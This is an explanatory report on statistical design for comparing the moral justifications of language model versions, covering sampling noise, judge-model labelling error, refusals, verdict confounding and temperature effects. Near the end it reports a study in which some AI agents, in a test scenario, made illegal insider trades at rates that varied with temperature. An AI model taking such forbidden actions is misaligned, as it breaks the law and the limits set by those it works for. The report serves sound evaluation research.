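# Statistical design for comparing moral justifications across language model versions

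## What is being compared, and why an unchanged model can look changed

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developer usually releases it in a series of *model versions*, each a fixed state of the model identified by a name or snapshot date. People ask these models moral questions, such as whether to lie to a dying relative or how to share out scarce hospital beds. When a new version is released, someone who has kept the old version's answers may want to know whether the moral reasons have changed, for example because the new answers seem to appeal to outcomes where the old ones appealed to duties.

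A model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, so two sets of answers from one unchanged version would differ. Reading two versions' answers side by side therefore cannot show whether the versions themselves differ. The comparison needs a design that accounts for this variation, and published work often lacks one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers (papers that score models on a set of questions), of which only 16 percent reported any statistics. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares models from several developers, names its small sample of responses and questions as the greatest threat to its findings.

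### Verdicts, justifications and two kinds of moral reason

An answer to a moral question normally contains a *verdict*, which says what someone should do, and a *justification*, which gives the reasons for that verdict. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models a well-known philosophical case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and you can stop it by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that pushing the stranger is not permissible because it "uses them as a mere means to an end". Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered that it is permissible because saving five lives "produces significantly more total well-being than saving one".

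In that pair, the verdict and the justification both differ, but one can differ without the other. A hypothetical third answer might reject the push because people who feared such treatment would avoid railways and footbridges, and more harm would result in the end. This answer would share Claude's verdict but give Gemini's kind of reason, so a comparison of verdicts alone would count it as agreement with Claude.

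A *consequentialist* reason supports or opposes an act because of its effects. Utilitarianism, the most prominent consequentialist theory, holds that the right act is the one that maximises overall well-being or minimises harm, so a utilitarian justification typically weighs the benefits and harms of each option.

A *deontological* reason appeals to a duty, a right or a rule that does not depend on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts deontologists with consequentialists over which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Deontologists can consider outcomes and deny only that good results are all that matters, so a justification that mentions lives saved is not necessarily consequentialist. When Madur asked about the easier variant of the case, in which a lever diverts the trolley towards a single worker, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled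 its own reasoning utilitarian but added a deontological consideration, that the worker was not being used as a means in the same direct way as in some other variants.

A justification's *framework label* is the category a coder assigns to it, and a *framework share* is the proportion of a version's answers with a given label. Assigning labels is a separate measurement problem, so to focus on the statistical problem, we assume that each answer already has one correct label for its main reason.

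A model's justification may not describe the process that produced its verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley-style dilemmas about a self-driving car and asked for the reasoning either before or after the decision. They measured the proportion of consequentialist reasons minus the proportion of deontological ones, on a scale from −1 to +1. The same models, given the same dilemmas, averaged 0.05 when they reasoned first and a noticeably more consequentialist 0.23 when they explained themselves afterwards. Comparing justifications therefore shows what two versions write under particular instructions, and a claim about how they reason would need other evidence.

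### How sampling noise imitates a change

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the process repeats, so an early pick of "would" instead of "violates" can change the rest of the sentence.

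A model version has a probability distribution over answers to a given question, rather than a single answer, and each answer a researcher collects is one draw from that distribution. *Sampling noise* is the variation between answers from the same version to the same question under the same settings.

Suppose a model version cites consequences as its main reason in exactly half of its answers to some question. A researcher collects five answers this month and five next month, and nobody changes the model in between. Each answer is like a fair coin toss, so the ten answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The two months have the same number of consequentialist answers in 252 of these outcomes, and the counts differ by one in 420. In the remaining 352, or 34 percent, the counts differ by two or more, which is a gap of at least 40 percentage points. The researcher therefore has about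 a one in three chance of getting a gap at least as large as four out of five answers in one month and two out of five in the other from an unchanged model.

The noise is greatest when the version cites consequences in half of its answers. If it cited them in 90 percent, the same 40-point gap would occur about 10 percent of the time. Collecting more answers reduces the noise, but slowly. With ten answers a month and an even split, a gap of 40 points or more still occurs 12 percent of the time, and a gap of 20 points or more occurs about half the time.

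Real models' verdicts are often not very evenly split. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum through four models, three times each. The three verdicts failed to agree in 3.9 percent of cases for GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, and 13.4 percent for DeepSeek V3, the least steady. They used these rates as a noise floor. Small edits to the wording changed 7.5 percent of verdicts on average, which they judged largely within the floor. This is the right kind of comparison, but each model needs its own noise estimate because the average can obscure differences between models. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts after such edits, nearly twice its own floor.

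Other set-ups produce far more variation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated moral questions at temperature 1 and found identical answers in only 40 percent of the repeated combinations of question and wording. The figure ranged from 9.5 to 78.5 percent across model set-ups.

Reasons seem to vary more than verdicts. Madur drew three answers per scenario from each of ten configurations (five models, with extended reasoning on or off). Depending on the configuration, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, while the ethical framework the model named for its own answer varied on 4 to 22. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since the models chose among six frameworks but only two verdicts. Three draws can also miss variation in the reasons. A version that gives one reason four times in five and another the rest of the time will produce three identical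 labels about half the time, so the reasons probably vary on more scenarios than these counts show. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and the labels are the models' own, but it suggests that justifications are noisier to compare than verdicts.

### The statistical terms

In a hypothetical example, the same model version answers one question ten times on Monday and ten times on Tuesday. Six of Monday's answers and four of Tuesday's are consequentialist, an observed difference of 20 percentage points.

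The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its random error, or more exactly the spread the estimate would show if someone repeated the whole sampling many times. For a share *s* from *n* independent yes-or-no results, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

Monday's 60 percent has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 points, and so does Tuesday's 40 percent. Because the two shares are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 22 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 20 points.

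A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from an estimate and its standard error. The common 95 percent version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly −23 to +63 points, though this is a crude approximation with so few answers. If the method's assumptions hold, 95 percent of the intervals from many repetitions of the study will contain the true value, but this is not the probability that any particular interval contains it.

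The *null hypothesis* is usually the assumption that the true difference is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. If a version's answers are evenly split, two sets of ten answers will differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time, so an observed gap of 20 points has a p-value of 0.50. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

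A small p-value does not show which assumption failed, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The two versions may differ, or the researcher may have changed a setting between the two collections or picked out the most striking question after looking at the answers. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

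*Power* is the probability, calculated before the data are collected, that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a particular true difference exists. For example, a researcher might report a change on a question only when two sets of ten answers differ by at least 50 percentage points. If the model is unchanged and splits evenly between two answers, this rule would produce a false alarm about 4 percent of the time. But if the true share of one answer fell from 50 to 30 percent, the rule would detect the fall only about 12 percent of the time. With power that low, a finding of "no significant difference" is close to uninformative.

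### The levels of the data, and the Old and New comparison

In this report's hypothetical running example, a researcher has access to two versions of a model, Old and New, and wants to know whether the share of answers whose main reason is consequentialist has changed. The data have four levels.

| Level | Meaning | Number in the invented comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A subject area, such as lying or medical triage | 40 |
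| Scenario | One moral case within a topic | 200 (5 per topic) |
| Prompt | The exact text sent to the model: one scenario in one wording | 200 (1 per scenario) |
| Sample | One answer from one version to one prompt | 4,000 (10 per prompt from each version) |

Each scenario here has one wording, so prompts and scenarios match one to one. The two terms still need to be kept distinct, because a second wording of the same scenario would add a prompt without adding a scenario.

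The 4,000 samples are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence about New and Old, because ten answers to one prompt resemble one another. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller writes the score on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the average the model would reach over endless repetitions of that question and *ε*ᵢ is the random part of a given answer's score. A model's answers to the same prompt are alike because they share *x*ᵢ. Averaging more samples of a prompt reduces the random part but does not change *x*ᵢ, which differs from one scenario to the next.

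Suppose New and Old were the same model, evenly split on every prompt. Sampling noise alone would give the difference between them a standard error of 22 points on a single prompt. About 23 of the 200 prompts would then show a gap of 40 points or more, enough to fill a page with examples that seem to show a change. The risk of mistaking noise for a change grows with the number of separate tests. The standard error falls to 10 points for a topic average and to 1.6 points for the average over all 200 prompts.

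### Three claims that need different evidence

The overall average is the most precise figure to report, but only as a statement about these 200 scenarios. "The reasons have changed" can mean at least three things. Sampling noise is the only difficulty in testing the narrowest of them, but the others raise further problems.

For the claim "the reasons changed on this prompt," the population is all the answers each version would give to one fixed text. With enough samples of that text, a researcher can test the claim to any desired precision, and answers to other scenarios are irrelevant.

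The claim that *the reasons changed on this topic* covers untested scenarios of the same kind as well as the tested ones. If Old and New have identical true shares on four of five lying scenarios, and the consequentialist share falls from 80 to 30 percent on the fifth, the topic average falls by 10 points. With thousands of samples per prompt, the researcher could be sure of that 10-point fall, but would still need to test more lying scenarios to learn whether others would show any change.

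To claim that the reasons changed across moral questions in general, a study needs many topics as well as many scenarios, and some argument that the topics cover the range of moral questions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a closely related distinction for tests with right and wrong answers. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Moral justifications have no answer key, but the distinction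 still applies because it concerns which questions a result covers, not how the answers are scored.

The idea of a random draw carries over less well. Miller asks the reader to imagine that the questions in a test were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population, but nobody has a list of all moral scenarios to draw from. Madur wrote his 100 himself, working largely from the philosophical and psychological literature, and most researchers will do something similar. The formulas for the wider claims still apply to such a set if we assume it behaves like a random draw. If whoever wrote the lying scenarios favoured cases in which a lie saves a life, the interval for that topic will be too narrow, and taking more samples will not reveal the problem.

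## Turning written justifications into data

The calculations so far assumed that every answer already has one correct framework label, but somebody has to read each answer and assign one. The comparison of Old and New has 4,000 answers, so most researchers would use a *judge model*, a separate language model with written instructions for labelling. Several choices in those instructions can change the result.

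Samway and colleagues gave language models 640 trolley dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two people or groups. The people and groups vary in age, gender, social status, fitness and size (from one to five people). The researchers collected 425,600 responses, usually five per scenario from each model at temperature 1. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the reasoning in each response with MoralLens, their scheme of 16 reasons.

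### One main label or several

MoralLens lets the judge give each response several labels, listed with the most relevant first. Responses received 1.72 labels on average. To combine them, the researchers gave the first label a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Their gap score (consequentialist minus deontological) uses these weighted labels.

The choice of rule can change the score a great deal. Suppose an answer appeals mainly to the number of lives saved, then adds that all people have equal worth and that the law forbids discrimination. It gets one consequentialist label followed by two deontological ones. The answer scores −0.33 if all three labels count equally, +0.09 under the declining weights, and +1 if only the first label counts.

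When comparing Old and New, giving each answer a single main label produces a yes-or-no outcome, so the standard error formula for a share applies directly. But a single label ignores secondary reasons. If New began adding "and this would also do the most good" to every duty-based answer, the share of answers whose main reason is consequentialist would not change. Also recording whether an answer contains any consequentialist reason would catch this, but that measure tends to rise with length because longer answers have room for more reasons of every kind. A researcher can easily get both measures by asking the judge for a ranked list of reasons, as MoralLens does, and taking the main label from the top. The researcher should name the primary measure before seeing the results.

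### A fixed scheme or categories found in the answers

A coding scheme can come from moral theory, from the answers themselves, or from both, as in MoralLens. Samway and colleagues read about 100 responses from various models, identified 16 recurring reasons, and sorted eight under consequentialism and eight under deontology. They then froze the list, with an "Other" label for anything that did not fit.

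The resulting categories closely fit their material. "Save the Strong" and "Max Dependents" (save the person on whom more people depend) make sense for a car crash but not for a question about lying. A study of 40 topics needs either broader categories or a separate list of reasons for each topic, with every list mapped to the same few frameworks.

Some of the sorting is open to dispute. MoralLens counts "Save the Vulnerable" as deontological but "Max Hope", which means saving the weaker person so that everyone has a better chance of surviving, as consequentialist. An answer that favours a frail man could get either label, depending on the wording of a phrase. The researchers acknowledge that such boundaries are unclear and that their two theories leave out others, such as virtue ethics. Anyone comparing versions should therefore keep the detailed labels as well as the framework, so that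 a critic can move a disputed reason to the other framework and check whether the difference between versions remains.

If a researcher derives the categories from Old's answers alone, reasons that only New gives will end up under "Other", and New will seem to give fewer reasons of every named kind. The pilot answers should therefore come from both versions in equal numbers, with the version names removed. The researcher should then freeze the categories and collect fresh answers for the comparison. Otherwise, a category that someone created because it looked more common in New would be tested on the same answers that suggested it.

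### Refusals and unusable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer a moral question, or answer in a format the researcher's software cannot read. In these cases, Samway and colleagues repeated the question, up to a limit of ten attempts. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, though some needed many more, and the researchers noticed that many apparent refusals were formatting failures. Their scores therefore describe the valid answers a model eventually gives.

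If two versions refuse at different rates, retries can make their reasons appear to differ. In a hypothetical example, the old version answers a prompt 100 times, giving a consequentialist main reason in 50 answers and a deontological one in 50. The new version does the same, except that it refuses in 20 of the cases where the old version would have given a deontological reason. That leaves 50 consequentialist and 30 deontological answers, so the consequentialist share of valid answers rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. Retrying until every answer is valid gives the same 62.5 percent on average and also removes the refusals from the record.

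It is better to treat refusal as a separate outcome and keep the first attempt. The researcher can then report each version's refusal rate and its framework share among all attempts and among answered attempts. In the example, refusals rise from 0 to 20 percent, while appeals to consequences stay at 50 percent of all attempts but rise from 50 to 62.5 percent of answered attempts. A reader with all three figures can see that New did not appeal to consequences more often.

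Formatting failures need different treatment. If an answer gives a clear reason but omits a required heading, the judge can still label it. If a length limit cut the answer off, the researcher should raise the limit for both versions and rerun that prompt on both. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used five prompt wordings on a multiple-choice test. One lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran on until the limit cut them off. After he excluded that wording, the terms related to prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised this to 70 percent. Retries may also hide a real change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) suspects this happened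 when he asked again after a reply ran out of space.

### When a change of verdict looks like a change of reasons

Verdicts and reasons tend to be correlated. Someone who says that the car should save five people will usually mention the number of lives, while someone who says it should not swerve will more often mention a duty. If New reaches one verdict more often than Old does, the mix of reasons will shift even if both models justify each verdict in the same way.

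Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of answers choosing "save five" cite consequences as their main reason, and 20 percent of the other answers do. Old chooses "save five" in 60 percent of its answers, so its consequentialist share is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 percent. New cites consequences at the same rate as Old for each verdict but chooses "save five" 80 percent of the time, so its share is 76 percent. The share does rise by 14 points, but only because New chooses "save five" more often.

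The overall share can even move in the opposite direction to the shares for each verdict. The version in the last row of the table cites consequences less often than Old for both verdicts, but its overall share is higher.

| Invented version | Answers choosing "save five" | Consequentialist share among those | Consequentialist share among the others | Overall consequentialist share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
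| Old | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| New, with the same reasons for each verdict | 80% | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| New, with fewer consequentialist reasons for each verdict | 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |

The remedy is to compare the versions within each verdict as well as overall. To get a single number, the researcher can weight both versions to the same mix of verdicts, such as their average of 70 percent "save five". Old's share would then be 69 percent and the share for the version in the last row 59 percent, a fall of 10 points. The change in verdicts adds 14 points, which gives the observed rise of 4. The researcher has to do this separately for each scenario, because "save five" has no counterpart in a question about lying. If a version always gives the same verdict on a scenario, it provides no justifications for the other verdict to compare.

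The within-verdict figure should not replace the overall one. New may choose "save five" more often because it gives more weight to consequences, and holding the verdicts equal would then remove part of the change the researcher wanted to find. The answers that switched verdict may also be unusual. If New says "save five" in borderline cases, with weaker appeals to the number of lives saved, the share within that verdict can fall even though New justifies the clear cases as Old did.

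Differences in verdicts may help explain why Samway and colleagues found less consequentialist reasons when models reasoned before deciding than when they decided first. On a measure of how often a model saves the larger group, which runs from 0 to 1, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. One would expect more choices for the larger group to bring more talk of numbers, and so more consequentialist reasons. But the models that most often saved the larger group also tended to appeal to the equal worth of all people, which MoralLens counts as deontological, so only a breakdown by verdict would show whether verdicts explain the difference. The two conditions also differed in one word of the prompt. Models told to decide first kept reasoning first under the heading "Scratchpad", so the researchers changed it to "Reasoning" in that condition.

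### What the judge's mistakes do to the comparison

A judge model will mislabel some answers. Its *sensitivity* is the proportion of truly consequentialist answers that it labels consequentialist, and its *specificity* is the proportion of all other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The share that the researcher observes is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

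If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, a true share of 50 percent appears as 47.5 percent and a true share of 60 percent appears as 55 percent. The 10-point shift therefore appears as 7.5 points. In general, the judge multiplies any shift by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75, if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when they are the same before and after a change. According to the formula, this is true when nothing has changed, because the judge misreads both versions equally. When something has changed, the judge still understates the change, so the study needs more data to detect it.

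Errors that differ between versions are more dangerous, because they can make it look as if the share has shifted when it hasn't. Suppose 60 percent of each version's answers are truly consequentialist, but the judge recognises 85 percent of Old's consequentialist answers and 90 percent of New's, perhaps because New states its reasons more plainly. The judge would then label 55 percent of Old's answers and 58 percent of New's as consequentialist. With the invented comparison's standard error of 1.6 points, this false 3-point shift is already close to statistical significance, and collecting more answers would make it significant.

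Versions of a model can differ in style without differing in moral outlook. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas by rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged better. Each prompt told the model which ethical framework to argue from. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model's use of "must", "should" and similar words rose by about one standard deviation, and its use of "because" fell. The researchers call the result "a register, not an ethical doctrine". Of the stylistic features they tracked, 86 percent moved in the same direction under every assigned framework, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in answers assigned the Kantian framework. A judge that took "must" as a sign of duty would probably have labelled the later answers more deontological, including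 the utilitarian ones.

A single accuracy figure for the judge does not rule this out. For MoralLens, two graduate students labelled responses by hand, one labelling 64 and the other only eight, and the judge reached an F1 score of 0.82 against their labels. F1 combines the proportion of the judge's labels that the students also gave (0.845) with the proportion of the students' labels that the judge also gave (0.859). All the responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in the reason-first condition, so the judge's accuracy on reasons given after the decision is unknown. The score also counts confusing two consequentialist reasons as an error, even though both belong to the same framework, so the judge may be better at identifying frameworks than 0.82 suggests.

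That leaves some doubt, though probably not much, about the main difference between the two conditions. The average gap scores correspond to consequentialist shares of roughly 53 percent (reasons first) and 62 percent (decision first). To produce this difference alone, the judge would have to be about 9 percentage points more likely to apply a consequentialist label in the decision-first condition, whatever the true reason.

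#### Hiding the version and checking both

The researcher can remove one source of unequal errors by hiding the version from the judge. This involves deleting model names from the answers, shuffling Old's and New's together, and labelling them all in the same period with the same judge and instructions. If the judge labelled Old's answers last year and New's this year, a change in the judge could be mistaken for a change in the model. MoralLens also gave its judge only the reasoning, which stops the judge from inferring the reason from the decision. These steps don't hide differences in writing style, which could still reveal the version.

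To find out whether style matters, people have to label a random sample of answers from both versions without seeing the version or the judge's label. This takes more labels than studies usually collect. If the judge's sensitivity is about 0.85, estimating the difference in sensitivity to within 5 points takes about 390 truly consequentialist answers from each version. If 60 percent of answers are truly consequentialist, that means labelling about 650 per version. At least two people should label some of the same answers, because human coders also disagree about moral reasons, and the judge cannot be more accurate than the labels used to check it.

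#### Correcting the shares

The human labels can also correct the estimate. One method solves the formula above for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting each version's share with its own error rates changes both Old's 55 percent and New's 58 percent to 60 percent, so the false shift disappears. If the researcher had checked only Old and applied its error rates to both versions, New's corrected share would have been 64 percent, and the false shift would have grown from 3 points to 4.

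Another method, which needs no error rates, is to take the judge's share over all the answers and add the average of the human label minus the judge label in the randomly chosen subset. In the example, the judge's share is 5 points too low for Old and 2 points too low for New, so adding these differences again gives 60 percent for both. If some answers were more likely than others to be chosen for human labelling, for instance because the researcher picked more of the cases where the judge seemed unsure, the calculation has to weight the labelled answers to correct for this.

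The correction makes the estimated difference less precise. With 2,000 judge labels and 300 human labels per version, and treating the answers as independent for simplicity, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The uncorrected difference has a standard error of 1.6 points but is off by 3 points. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 4.0 points, so adding the judge labels helps, but less than one would expect from their number.

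### How much of the uncertainty comes from the judge

Published estimates of how much the judge contributes to measurement error seem to conflict. Messing's framework, *total evaluation error*, treats the tested items, the judging prompt, the temperature and the judge as separate sources of variation. It estimates the size of each with a mixed-effects model, a regression that measures how much results vary from group to group. He applied it to 141 responses from four models on a safety benchmark, using three judge models, several wordings of the judging prompt and repeated calls.

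Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7 percent, and differences in how the wording of the judging prompt affected each judge added 12.4 percent. Differences between responses in the same hazard category contributed 20.8 percent, while variation between repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5 percent. In this study and in one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

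Kaplan, by contrast, attributes only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in his comparisons to the classifier, his term for the judge. His figures are lower mainly because he measured how consistent one classifier was, whereas Messing measured how much three judges' labels differed. Kaplan's classifier scored the same 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. The percentages are also shares of different totals. Kaplan's refer to the variability of individual replies, where the tested model's own randomness is large, while Messing's refer to the variance of an average, in which most of that randomness has already cancelled out.

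*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge model's scores are consistent but biased in a direction specific to that judge, so repeating one judge "sharpens a biased estimate". The judge's temperature setting caused much of the variation between repeats but hardly affected how strict each judge was. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge on the same responses moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts. Asking the judge for only a label changed the outcome on a further 28.2 percent of prompts and lowered the overall score by about 4 points. A claim about one prompt is therefore more affected by the judge's randomness than a claim about the average, and the judge's instructions need to stay fixed throughout.

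Messing's 43.8 percent does not carry over directly to a comparison of two versions, because it describes the uncertainty of a score, and a judge that is equally strict with Old and New affects both scores alike. A judge distorts the comparison when it is stricter with one version than with the other, and Messing says that his model leaves out interactions between the judge and the tested model. His advice to use several judges does carry over. With three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt, his projected standard error fell by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, lowered it by only another 5 percent.

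Each judge should label the justifications from both versions, and the researcher should calculate the difference between New and Old separately for each judge. If one judge's labels give shares of 45 percent for Old and 52 percent for New, and another's give 60 and 67, the judges disagree about the level by 15 points but agree on a 7-point rise. If the second judge's labels instead give 60 percent for both versions, the finding depends on the choice of judge, and the researcher should report that. Agreement between judges is encouraging but does not replace the human labels, since all the judges may respond to the same quirk of style.

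### Tests on the whole text

Some tests can detect any kind of difference between two sets of texts without using labels. A researcher can train a simple program to predict which version wrote an answer, using word counts or another numerical summary of the text, and check its accuracy on answers it has not seen. The researcher then shuffles the version names within each prompt many times, repeating the training and testing each time, to find out what accuracy chance alone would produce. If the program does clearly better with the true names, the versions write differently. Because the method needs no coding scheme, it can reveal a change that nobody thought to create a category for.

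Such a test cannot identify a moral framework, because it responds just as much to longer sentences, more bullet points or more frequent use of "must". It would very likely find a strong difference between early and late answers from the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained, although they assigned the same frameworks throughout. The test can also miss a change of framework that alters few words, such as a change from "because it would wrong her" to "because it would hurt her".

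## Setting the temperature and the reasoning mode

The temperature and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can shift the framework share of an unchanged version. They can also hide or exaggerate a difference between two versions.

### What temperature does to a share

A model's next-token probabilities come from scores called *logits*, which the software converts with the softmax formula, shown here in the form used by Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*:

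*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scaled logits, which raises the probability of the most likely token. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

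Suppose Old and New each answer a prompt with a single token that names one of two kinds of reason, consequentialist or not. At temperature *T*, the probability of the consequentialist option is 1 / (1 + exp(−*d* / *T*)), where *d* is its logit minus the other option's. In this invented example, *d* is 0.1 for Old and −0.1 for New.

| Temperature | Old's consequentialist share (invented) | New's consequentialist share (invented) | Difference |
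|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

A 5-point difference at temperature 1 becomes a complete reversal at temperature 0. Temperature 0 can also hide a large difference. If the gap were 2.0 in Old and 0.2 in New, the share of consequentialist answers would fall from 88 to 55 percent at temperature 1, but both versions would give the consequentialist answer every time at temperature 0.

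This calculation is exact for a single token but only a guide for a written justification, because the software applies the formula at every token and the most likely opening may not lead to the most common reason. Suppose that at temperature 1 a version opens 40 percent of its answers with "Saving", 30 percent with "Using" and 30 percent with "Pushing". If "Saving" always leads to a consequentialist reason and the other two openings always lead to a deontological one, deontological reasons make up 60 percent of the answers at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0.

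### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw and with it the sampling noise, but Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, its average scores on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance across questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every average above one half becomes 1 and every average below it becomes 0, which triples the variance to 1/4. Collecting more answers to the same questions cannot reduce this variance.

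Switching to temperature 0 can also change the overall score. If the questions' average scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the switch raises the mean score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance across questions about fivefold.

Miller's example concerns one model's score, but for a comparison of two similar versions, temperature 0 does better because the rounding mostly affects both in the same way. Suppose Old's true shares are spread evenly from 5 to 100 percent over the 200 invented scenarios, New's are 5 points lower on every scenario, and each answer is again a single token. At temperature 0, only the ten or so scenarios with Old just above 50 percent and New just below would change, each by 100 points, so the average change is still about 5 points. With one answer per prompt from each version, the standard error of that average is 1.6 points. At temperature 1, it would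 be 4.2 points with one answer and 1.3 points with ten.

In this example, one response at temperature 0 gives nearly the same precision as ten samples. But the average is right only because the shares are spread so evenly. Temperature 0 would show no change if Old's shares all lay between 60 and 90 percent, and a complete reversal if they all lay between 50 and 55 percent.

Temperature 0 also makes the answers easier for others to reproduce, and it suits researchers who want to know a version's preferred answer or are studying an application that runs at that setting. None of these reasons supports a claim about the mix of justifications that people see at a higher temperature.

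### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A language model adds many terms to compute its logits. If the two highest logits are nearly equal, a rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

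The order of the sums can change because a server processes several requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses this order according to the shape of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce different text depending on whether it is processed alone or with other requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that rounding alone does not fully explain the variation. The calculation may give identical results whenever the batch is the same, but a customer cannot control which other requests arrive at the same time. Fixing the random seed does not help, because a seed controls only the random draw.

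*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with greedy decoding in five batch conditions. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58 from the output of the prompt run alone. It matched in batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts and in a mixed batch of 128. A test of one prompt shows that such a divergence can happen, but not how often.

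Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones made the outputs much more repeatable. Researchers can choose 32-bit calculation when they run an open model themselves, but usually not when they use a commercial service.

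### Temperature in studies of moral answers

In an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) report the clearest evidence that temperature can matter. They gave seven models a published scenario in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information, and drew 300 samples from each model at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3 percent of samples at temperature 0 and 53.3 percent at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7 percent at temperature 0 to about 30 percent at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in 59 to 76 percent of samples, slightly less often at higher temperatures, and three other models never did.

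DeepSeek's rate fell again above a temperature of 0.6. In the two-option formula, a minority share rises steadily towards 50 percent as the temperature increases, so a researcher could not have predicted this curve from a single setting.

At a fixed temperature, six repeated runs of 300 samples varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest run, it is roughly what sampling noise would produce, since six runs of 300 evenly split answers typically span about 7 points. Surprisingly, the variation was no smaller at temperature 0. If each model had produced identical outputs at that setting, its rate would have been 0 or 100 percent, but DeepSeek's was 5.3 percent, which means that about 16 of 300 samples ended differently from the rest.

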